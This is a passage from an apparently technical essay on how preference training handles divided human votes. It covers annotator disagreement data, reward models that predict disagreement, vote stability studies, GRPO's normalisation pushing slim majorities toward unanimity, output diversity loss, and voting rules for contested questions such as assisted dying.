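Suppose 100 people compare the two replies to the professor. Ninety barely read them and pick at random, while the other ten read carefully and all prefer the polite one. The polite reply gets about 55 votes. This case supports the noise view, because one reply really is better and most of the disagreement is error. But the log-odds of 55 per cent are only 0.20, which greatly understates the gap the careful readers saw. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a correction that assumes a true preference exists, estimates how reliably each annotator reports it, and gives reliable annotators more weight. On the question about meat, the same method could rate people as unreliable merely for being in the minority.

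People may also read an unclear request differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If 55 per cent prefer the answer "1957", the other 45 per cent aren't mistaken, and the two groups don't have opposed values. If the model can give only one date, majority rule satisfies the most readers. But an answer that explains both would satisfy nearly everyone, so restraint is better here, with developers teaching the model to handle the ambiguity instead of pushing it towards either date.

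A 55 per cent share can also come from stable groups with opposed values. On the question about meat, 55 of 100 people might hold one view and 45 the other, and all of them would vote the same way next week. Log-odds then don't measure a shared quality, and the case for proportionality and restraint is strongest. Opposed tastes are easier to handle. If 55 per cent of people like short answers and 45 per cent like long ones, a model that divides its answers in those proportions suits only about half its readers, but it can suit them all by asking each user which they prefer.

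Finally, everyone might find the two responses almost equally good. Someone who counts the intensity of preferences would then want a small push, which the plain share and log-odds both give. Training on the sign of the majority would move the model a long way for a difference that people hardly notice.

The share alone cannot separate these cases, but further questions can help.

| Source of the split | The same people vote again | People grade their preference | Developers clarify the request |
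|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or uncertain voters | Many switch sides | Grades show little pattern | The split remains |
| Different readings of the request | Few switch | Often strong on both sides | The split shrinks |
| Opposed tastes or values | Few switch | Often strong on both sides | The split remains |
| Weak preferences all round | Many may switch | Mostly slight | The split remains |

### What annotators disagree about

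*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets that record every annotator's vote. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

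These figures alone don't show that people want different things. If one response in every pair were better, and each annotator picked it 90 per cent of the time, four annotators would still disagree on 34 per cent of pairs. Strong preferences in both directions are harder to explain as mistakes. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better than the other.

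To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Class | What divides the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
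| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Three of the researchers coded another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

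This is good evidence that the annotators had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that their preferences were settled. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses and did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. Someone with no firm view about length might choose the long answer today and the short one tomorrow, and the pair would still be counted as a disagreement about verbosity.

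Hate speech labels in the HateXplain dataset reveal more about people's reasons, because annotators also mark the words that justify their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58 per cent of these comparisons, the two annotators had more than half of their marked words in common. They had noticed much the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful, which does not look like carelessness. Three annotators per post were too few to show whether the differences came from culture or from individual interpretation.

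### Reward models that predict disagreement

Developers could push gently on divided pairs and hard on the rest if reward models could tell them apart, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models distinguish them poorly. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict the average score, from 1 to 5, that HelpSteer2 annotators gave each response. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was 1.22 points when annotators diverged, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Even for pairs that most annotators considered tied, the gap was 0.86.

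Training a reward model on every vote, instead of on the majority's verdict, makes it less confident about both agreed and divided pairs. For MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed, the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave the response it favoured fell from 79 to 67 per cent. For ties, it fell from 66 to 58 per cent. But the model became no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Developers have few votes on each pair, so the model has to estimate the share from the text. If it gives similar estimates for a 55 per cent majority and a 95 per cent one, training will push the AI model about equally hard towards the majority's preference in both cases.

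The researchers instead propose a distributional reward model, which gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean and a spread. Subtracting one response's score from the other's gives another normal distribution, which predicts how annotators will vote. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction means a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference, and a larger difference means a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predictions match the annotators' grades.

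Suppose the difference has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4. About 55 per cent of the distribution lies above zero, so a forced choice would split 55 to 45. The model predicts that 79 per cent of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either response. A mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2 would give the same 55–45 split, but the model would then predict that 27 per cent of annotators significantly prefer one response and 19 per cent significantly prefer the other. Grades can therefore distinguish weak preferences from strong disagreement, which a forced choice cannot do. They don't show whether the spread comes from differences between annotators or from individual annotators wavering.

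To test the method, the researchers measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The better of two Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models scored 0.62 and 0.65, a gain of about 0.16 on each dataset, and predicted which response annotators preferred about as well as the Bradley-Terry models did. But a model that scores 0.65 still rates the agreed pair as more divisive 35 per cent of the time, so a developer who used these predictions to hold back on divided questions would often hold back on agreed ones.

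Language models that judge other models' responses have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner about as often in diverging pairs (74 per cent) as in agreed ones (73 per cent). The researchers also looked at six cases in another benchmark where a model had replied to an unclear prompt by asking what the user meant. The judge marked that reply as the loser in five of them. Developers who rely on such judges may therefore train away the best response to an unclear request.

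### When people accept both answers

A forced choice produces a winner even when people would be happy with either response. Chua and colleagues therefore asked 20 Malaysians to rate each response separately as acceptable or not. The final data covered 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the three participants accepted more than one response, so training on a single winner would discard other responses they accepted.

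One prompt was about the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business practice. The researchers argue that such answers reflect different but valid ways of seeing a question.

However, the 79 per cent figure does little to support that argument. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the responses they rated. If each participant had accepted 65 per cent at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they weren't accepting responses at random, but the figure mainly shows that people accept most answers when a survey lets them.

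After a 55–45 vote, many people on each side may have found both responses acceptable. The study by Chua and colleagues is too small to show how often this happens. They chose participants for variety, not to represent Malaysia, and assigned prompts at random, so some people judged regional or ethnic issues that didn't concern them.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated votes come closest to separating noise from lasting disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on personal information and the other did not. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent if they had first called it "much better" and 59 per cent if they had called it "slightly better". (A second verdict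 of "about the same" counts as a change.)

If each vote matches a person's usual preference with probability c, two votes agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is 68 per cent when c is 80 per cent. If everyone had the same preference and erred that often, the share would be 80 per cent, so errors at this rate alone cannot explain a share of 55 per cent. Either people really disagree, or the two responses are so close that people err much more often than usual. If people were split into two opposed camps with the same error rate, a 55 per cent share would mean that about 58 per cent of them were in the larger camp.

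In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated a moral question many more times, asking people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the second of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people, who saw six of the cases twice in every session. Answers to one case split 52.9 to 47.1 per cent overall. Yet on average, each person gave their own more common answer 86.4 per cent of the time, whereas someone choosing at random would do so about 60 per cent of the time.

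Most of this nearly even split was lasting disagreement between people, by Saravanan and colleagues' test. Two votes by different people differ about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for two votes by the same person, after allowing for how much consistency varied between people. Lasting disagreement therefore accounts for about 30 of the 50 points.

The rest looks more like weak preference than carelessness. On that case, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. On the closely divided cases, they were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

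A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found similar rates of change. On average, people changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to settle on simpler rules that used fewer facts about the patients, while others varied unpredictably. A second vote doesn't show why someone changed sides, yet the researchers point out that developers should respect a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness.

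Repeated ratings can also reveal votes with no opinion behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one annotator in the PRISM dataset had rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical response differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. Because they chose only inconsistent ratings, the figures don't show how common such votes are overall.

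Errors can also favour one side, which the usual noise models don't allow for. Ghafouri and colleagues studied *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rate how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may be a side effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the result shows that if 55 per cent of people prefer a response, only a minority of those who answer consistently might prefer it.

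Repeating a vote does not show whether annotators understood the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can vote the same way every time, so their disagreement looks like a conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups use the criteria differently.

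### How little of the evidence concerns values

Datasets with many votes on the same prompt are rare. PRISM and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness have one annotator per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. Even ten votes are too few to identify a slim majority reliably. If 55 per cent of people prefer a response, it wins a majority of ten votes only about half the time.

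The same researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with about 5,000 people answering each of 60 everyday prompts. People chose among four responses to each prompt. Two expressed opposed values, such as religious and secular ones, one was balanced, and one was a standard response from Llama. People's choices varied widely within every country. Part of that variation may be chance, since each person's score on a pair of opposed values is based on about seven choices at most.

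The researchers had selected the survey responses to differ in values. When they sampled four responses in the usual way from each of 21 language models, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Annotators can't disagree about values if every response they see expresses the same ones. This may be one reason length and format account for so much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

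Political questions are rarer still. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that Community Alignment contains no political prompts, and that PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not rate responses to the same prompts. Stray and colleagues therefore asked 7,434 Americans to state their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control and to rate AI responses. About 19 people rated each response. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses that argued for one side scored about 0.75 with people on that side and just under 0.5 with their opponents. Random errors would not correlate with people's stated positions in this way, so the difference is strong evidence of opposed values.

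Responses that gave a paragraph to each side scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. So when people split 55–45 between two one-sided answers, both sides can still find a third answer fairly acceptable, even where their values conflict. But on abortion, conservatives rated the balanced response 26 points lower on a 100-point scale than the one that took their side.

None of these studies combines repeated votes with competing AI answers to a moral question. The kidney studies asked people to vote repeatedly, but the choices were between patients. Stray and colleagues used political answers, but each person rated only one response per issue, once. A small study would help a lot with the question about meat. If 300 people chose between the two views and chose again a few weeks later, Saravanan and colleagues' test could easily distinguish groups with settled views from people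 who were guessing.

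## What training does to a slim majority

Suppose a survey establishes that 51 per cent of people have a settled preference for one view on eating meat. The transform then determines how hard training should push on that share, but a real training run can depart from it because the reward model has to estimate the share from sparse votes, the training algorithm may rescale the scores, and someone has to decide when to stop.

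### Estimating a share that nobody observed

When each pair of responses gets only one vote, the reward model has to infer from similar pairs, such as those from other questions about animals, what share of people prefer each response. Halpern and colleagues point out that it must generalise to new responses, new prompts, and people who never voted.

A slim majority is hard to measure. If the true share is 51 per cent, a sample of 1,000 votes on equivalent pairs would put the minority's view ahead about a quarter of the time. Developers would need about 10,000 votes to put that share two standard errors above an even split. The pairs are also rarely equivalent. If 60 per cent of people take the same side on the questions that the reward model treats as similar, its estimate for meat may drift towards 60 per cent. The push at 60 per cent would be about ten times as large as at 51 per cent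 under both the plain share and log-odds, so an error in the estimate can matter more than the choice between those two transforms.

Pukdee and colleagues tested how the gaps between scores affect learning. They took a set of scores, made a second version with the same order but even spacing, and simulated votes from each. A model learned the order much more accurately from the evenly spaced version, because small errors more easily swap responses whose scores are nearly equal. The advantage shrank with more votes.

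### How GRPO rescales rewards

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward r. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Developers mostly use GRPO for maths and code, where a program can check the answers, but the rewards can also come from a reward model trained on votes.

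Suppose a group contains two answers on meat, one for each view, and the reward model scores them 0.04 apart, the log-odds of a 51 per cent share. Each score is 0.02 from the average and the standard deviation is also 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The scores for the two emails are 4.6 apart, but the distance from the average and the standard deviation are both 2.3, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this holds for any two unequal rewards. With the ordinary KL penalty, the push is 1/τ on both questions, which is the sign transform. GRPO therefore keeps only which score is higher, though developers may have trained the reward model to preserve log-odds.

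The result changes if a new person votes on each pair during training, with the winner getting a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The advantages are still +1 and −1, but the majority's view on meat now gets +1 only 51 per cent of the time, so its average advantage is 0.02. If the majority's share is p, the average is 2p − 1, so the push rises linearly with that share. The same algorithm can therefore produce majority rule or count every vote equally, depending on whether the votes are combined before or after the division.

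In larger groups, the advantages still don't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. Suppose five of eight answers give the majority's view on meat and three give the minority's. The advantages are 0.77 for the majority's view and −1.29 for the minority's, whether the scores are 0.04 apart or 4.6. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would be 0.015 and −0.025 for a gap of 0.04, and 1.7 and −2.9 for a gap of 4.6.

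Vojnovic and Yun explain that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying τ by it. If the model gives each response half the time, a τ of 0.1 acts like 0.002 on the question about meat and 0.23 on the email. The standard deviation also falls as the model gives one answer more often, so when that answer reaches 99 per cent, the effective penalty is only a fifth of what it was at an even split.

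GRPO's usual penalty also differs from the KL penalty used so far. Vojnovic and Yun show that it acts like the KL divergence with the two models swapped at the point where training settles. This penalises the trained model more for no longer giving responses that the reference model gives. The table uses this penalty, with τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time. It shows how often the trained model gives the favoured response if the reward model has learned the log-odds exactly.

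| Source of the reward | 51 per cent prefer it | 60 per cent prefer it | 99 per cent prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, groups of two | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Reward model, large groups | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| A fresh vote on each pair | 55.0% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| Reward model, large groups, no division | 59.6% | 89.2% | 98.9% |

These figures assume that only the view affects an answer's score, but in practice length and wording affect it too. If they give the scores a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantages for the two views on meat differ by 0.08 after dividing by the standard deviation, instead of by 2. GRPO scales the advantages to the same total spread for every prompt, so the gap between the views shrinks as other differences account for more of that spread. GRPO is therefore closest to majority rule when the answers differ mainly in the side they take.

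A similar problem arises if developers reward the majority's answer with 1 and every other answer with 0. For right-or-wrong rewards like these, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with large groups maximises (2/π) arcsin √t, where t is the chance that the model gives the rewarded answer. Raising the majority answer's share of outputs from 98 to 99 per cent adds about four times as much to this objective as raising it from 50 to 51. Training therefore pushes strongly towards removing the last few answers that give the minority's view.

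### Experiments with and without the division

Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the average without dividing brings back the reward term of ordinary RLHF. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Bradley-Terry reward model. The paper argues that when rewards are noisy and close together, the division magnifies tiny differences, many of which are errors. Removing it raised the model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 57.0 to 61.2 per cent, and the number of distinct answers it gave to open-ended prompts from 2.08 to 2.28. The model had given 5.28 distinct answers before training, so the division accounted for only a small part of the drop.

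*Pref-GRPO* (2025) found the same magnification in image generators, where nearly identical scores led models to exploit flaws in the reward model. The paper calls this an illusory advantage and replaces the scores with pairwise preferences. That would not by itself protect a slim majority, because normalising shares of 51 and 49 per cent by their spread also gives +1 and −1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the rewards for both prompts were equally noisy and the model gave each response half the time, that limit would be about 13,000 times as high for the question about meat as for the email.

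The division makes less difference when a program checks the answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of GRPO on school maths problems, using a one-billion-parameter model. The variants averaged between 49.7 and 53.7 per cent accuracy, and those that dropped the division gained little or nothing.

Dropping the division can also cause training to fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, 76 per cent of the model's outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, although accuracy hardly changed. When each reward was normalised separately, 81 per cent of outputs had the right format.

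Developers who need normalisation could divide by a number that many prompts share. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) does something like this, using the past average and spread of rewards for each group of people with similar preferences. Dividing the scores for meat and the email by the same number would only change τ, so the ratio of the two pushes would stay the same.

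### Training that aims at the shares and misses

The choice of algorithm can matter even when developers explicitly reward a model for matching people's opinions. Suppose an answer's reward is twice the share of people who hold the view it expresses, minus the share of the other answers in its group that express the same view. Without a KL penalty, the average reward is highest when the model expresses each view as often as people hold it.

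If a group has two answers and both give the same view on meat, they get equal rewards, so their advantages are zero. If they give different views, the majority's gets a reward of 1.02 and the minority's gets 0.98, so training moves the model towards the majority's view. The deduction for repetition is always the same for both answers, so it cancels out. Nothing offsets the majority's slightly higher reward, and the model ends up giving only the majority's view.

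Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO gives the majority view more than its share of outputs because it subtracts the group's average. An answer then gains when the others in its group do badly, so it gets no credit for adding variety that helps them. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. With four answers per group and two possible views, a 51 per cent majority would get 53 per cent of outputs, a 60 per cent majority would get 80 per cent, and any majority above two thirds would get all of them.

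The test used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered survey questions. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters learned to answer as a random adult from a given country and was then tested on 510 new questions. The error is the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's, measured after 200 training steps with two answers per group.

| Model | Error |
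|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.20 |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 0.49 |
| GRPO with the division | 0.51 |
| No group average subtracted | 0.13 |
| Each answer credited with its effect on the whole group | 0.08 |

With GRPO, the model gave the same answer at least 90 per cent of the time on 97 per cent of the test items, and most of this collapse happened within 50 steps. Every run used the same starting model, reward and number of steps, with no KL penalty, so the algorithm must have caused the differences. Gao and colleagues also show that the problem arises only when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. With an ordinary reward model, subtracting the average reward reduces noise without changing the training objective.

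### How much preference-trained models narrow

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions, a process that often includes preference training. They asked each model to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, and scored the predictions on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a uniform guess. Instruction training raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. The gain became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is an even split. With two options, that is roughly a 76–24 split, so a 51–49 question is well inside the range where training made predictions worse.

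In a statistical analysis, Hu and colleagues attributed a gain of 6.46 points directly to instruction training and a loss of 1.74 points to the trained models' narrower range of predictions. However, they read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer options, but asked the trained models to state percentages. They also measured how well models predict other people's answers, not how often a model takes each side itself.

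*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the variety of a model's answers at each stage of training. The researchers used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

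| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training began. The Think version learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the Instruct version used more varied sources and kept more variety until DPO. The loss of variety during DPO doesn't isolate the effect of votes, either. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of Olmo 3's preference pairs set a strong model's answer against a much weaker model's, without anyone judging them.

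Answers with similar wording can also express different opinions. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values, the Think version lost 78 per cent of its variety, yet its answers still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or just inconsistency. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, which is closer to what we would expect if training had made the model consistently take one side.

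### Separating the causes

None of these measurements identifies a transform, because τ, the length of training and the reference model can all produce similar narrowing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. With log-odds, a τ of 0.1 gives the majority's view on meat 59.9 per cent of outputs, and a τ of 0.01 gives it 98.2 per cent. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the developers had used majority rule. Checking a 60 or 70 per cent majority as well would not settle the question, because log-odds and majority rule would both make it nearly unanimous.

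Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, because it ties the entropy bonus used in preference matching to the pull towards the reference model. They give each its own coefficient, α for the entropy and τ for the pull. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(τ/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 matches the shares if the reference model is uniform. In experiments, a value between the usual τ and 1 worked best. A suggested explanation is that exaggerating majorities somewhat helps by removing noise, since raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the dataset.

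*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only works against it. Both accounts describe the same ratio of reward to penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. If it is, and τ is small, a slight advantage in reward can outweigh closeness to the reference model, and training may settle on very few outputs.

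Some recent methods leave out the KL penalty, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Without it, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring responses, so the result depends on when developers stop training. Suppose training follows the average update exactly, the two running examples don't affect each other, and the model starts by giving each response half the time. If the rewards are undivided log-odds and developers stop when the polite email reaches 99 per cent of outputs, the majority's view on meat will be at only about 56 per cent. It would take about 115 times as long to reach 99 per cent. With GRPO's division and large groups, both would reach 99 per cent at the same step.

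The effect of preference training also depends on the model it starts from. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied DPO to two models on two datasets of answers written by people. In every case, DPO made the real human answers less likely. When the researchers first trained a model to imitate those answers, DPO then moved its outputs further from them in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they applied the same DPO training to the original models, it moved outputs closer in three of the four. Someone who saw only the final models could not tell how much of their distance from human answers came from preference training.

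### What a developer would have to publish

The name of the algorithm doesn't tell an outsider how hard training pushed on a slim majority. GRPO and two popular variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, differ in how they handle the spread of rewards, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. A fixed τ can be misleading too. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts amounts to giving each prompt its own τ. To work out the push, an outsider would need to know:

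- how many people voted on each pair, what happened to ties, and whether developers kept every vote or only the majority's verdict;
- the loss and regularisation used to fit the votes;
- whether the rewards were fixed scores or fresh votes, and how the algorithm normalised them, including the group size;
- the type of penalty, the value of τ, and whether it varied between prompts;
- the learning rate, the number of steps, and how developers chose the final version;
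- how often the reference model gave each response.

Even with all this, an outsider would have to assume that the reward model estimated the shares correctly. Developers could measure the push more directly by taking questions with known shares, such as 51, 60, 75 and 99 per cent, and publishing how often the model gave each response before and after preference training. The push is the change in log-odds. With 10,000 answers from each model to a closely divided question, the standard error of the push would be about 0.03, small enough to detect the push of 0.1 that the plain share gives at 51 per cent when τ is 0.1. Responses that almost everyone rejects may be too rare to count, so developers would have to calculate their probabilities from the model itself.

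Outsiders could run this test on Olmo 3, since they can download the versions from before and after DPO. Its developers also published the sources of its preference data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists how many prompts came from each. The test would show how far preference training moved the model on the question about meat. But the pairs that nobody judged have no preference share to compare with that change.

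## One contested question under every rule

Even if developers could control exactly how far training pushes a model, they would still have to choose a rule for how far to push it. Suppose a user asks whether doctors should be able to help terminally ill patients to die. The model can argue for assisted dying, argue against it, or give a balanced answer. Suppose also that in a large survey, 52 per cent of people rank "for" first, the balanced answer second and "against" last, and the other 48 per cent rank them in reverse. "For" then beats each of the other answers by 52 to 48, and the balanced answer beats "against" by the same margin.

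### The outputs under each rule

In this example, the reference model gives each of the three answers a third of the time, and the comparison pool contains all three equally. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as an even split, "for" wins (50 + 52 + 52)/3, or 51.3 per cent, of its comparisons, the balanced answer wins 50 per cent, and "against" wins 48.7 per cent. Under the plain share with τ = 0.1, each gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the next one by exp(0.0133/0.1), or 1.14.

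| Rule | For | Balanced | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share, τ = 0.1 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Log-odds, τ = 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Log-odds, τ = 0.4 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Sign of the majority, τ = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional first choices | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| No push below 55 per cent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Multiplying τ by 4 makes log-odds match the plain share, because every vote here is close to an even split. Log-odds with τ = 0.1 and proportional first choices both give "for" 52 per cent of the time. This is a coincidence, since with τ = 0.05 log-odds would give "for" 68 per cent of the time.

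Under the plain share, the balanced answer makes up a third of the outputs only because it did in the reference model. If the reference model gave it 5 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly, the trained model would also give it 5 per cent of the time. Preference matching with a fitted reward, the other proportional method, gives 35, 33 and 32 per cent.

### What the balanced answer is worth

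Suppose everyone values their favourite answer at 1, the opposing answer at 0 and the balanced answer at v. On average, "for" is worth 0.52, "against" 0.48 and the balanced answer v. The balanced answer has the highest average if v is 0.9 and the lowest if v is 0.1. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the table above doesn't change. The next table shows the average value people get from each rule.

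| Rule | v = 0.9 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share, τ = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Log-odds, τ = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Majority rule | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Proportional first choices | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always balanced | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Developers who knew v could train on the average value instead. With τ = 0.1, the model would give the balanced answer 96 per cent of the time if v were 0.9 and 1 per cent of the time if v were 0.1.

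The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected on 20 political issues give a rough estimate of v. Conservatives' rating of the balanced answer was (0.68 − 0.47)/(0.74 − 0.47), or 78 per cent, of the way from their rating of the opposing answer to their rating of their own side's, and the figure for liberals is the same. If people rated answers about assisted dying this way, the balanced answer would have the highest average rating unless one side had more than about 78 per cent of the population.

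Assisted dying was not among the 20 issues, and v can vary a lot. On abortion, conservatives preferred their own side's answer to the balanced one by 26 points, almost as much as the average gap between own-side and opposing answers. If the 48 per cent felt that way about assisted dying, their v would be close to 0.04. If the 52 per cent still had a v of 0.78, the balanced answer would average 0.42, less than "for".

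### What people want from a model on split questions

Most of the available evidence favours balanced answers on political questions. Stray and colleagues asked people whether answers were fair. On average, agreement was no more than 2 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers that favoured the person's own side. People gave very low ratings to 4 per cent of balanced answers and 14 per cent of one-sided ones. Andrew Hall and his co-authors tested models prompted to be neutral. Users thought the neutral answers were less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

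*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate things an answer might do, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants rated presenting arguments on both sides positively and taking a clear one-sided stance negatively. One participant wanted the model to stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way.

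But people don't want neutrality on every moral question. In another prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the criteria to four that were highly rated and compatible. One was a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another was affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones.

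People also distinguish what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. For example, someone might want a balanced answer to a plain question about assisted dying, but a one-sided speech when preparing for a debate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, often found this distinction in 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. People can't express it by voting between two responses.

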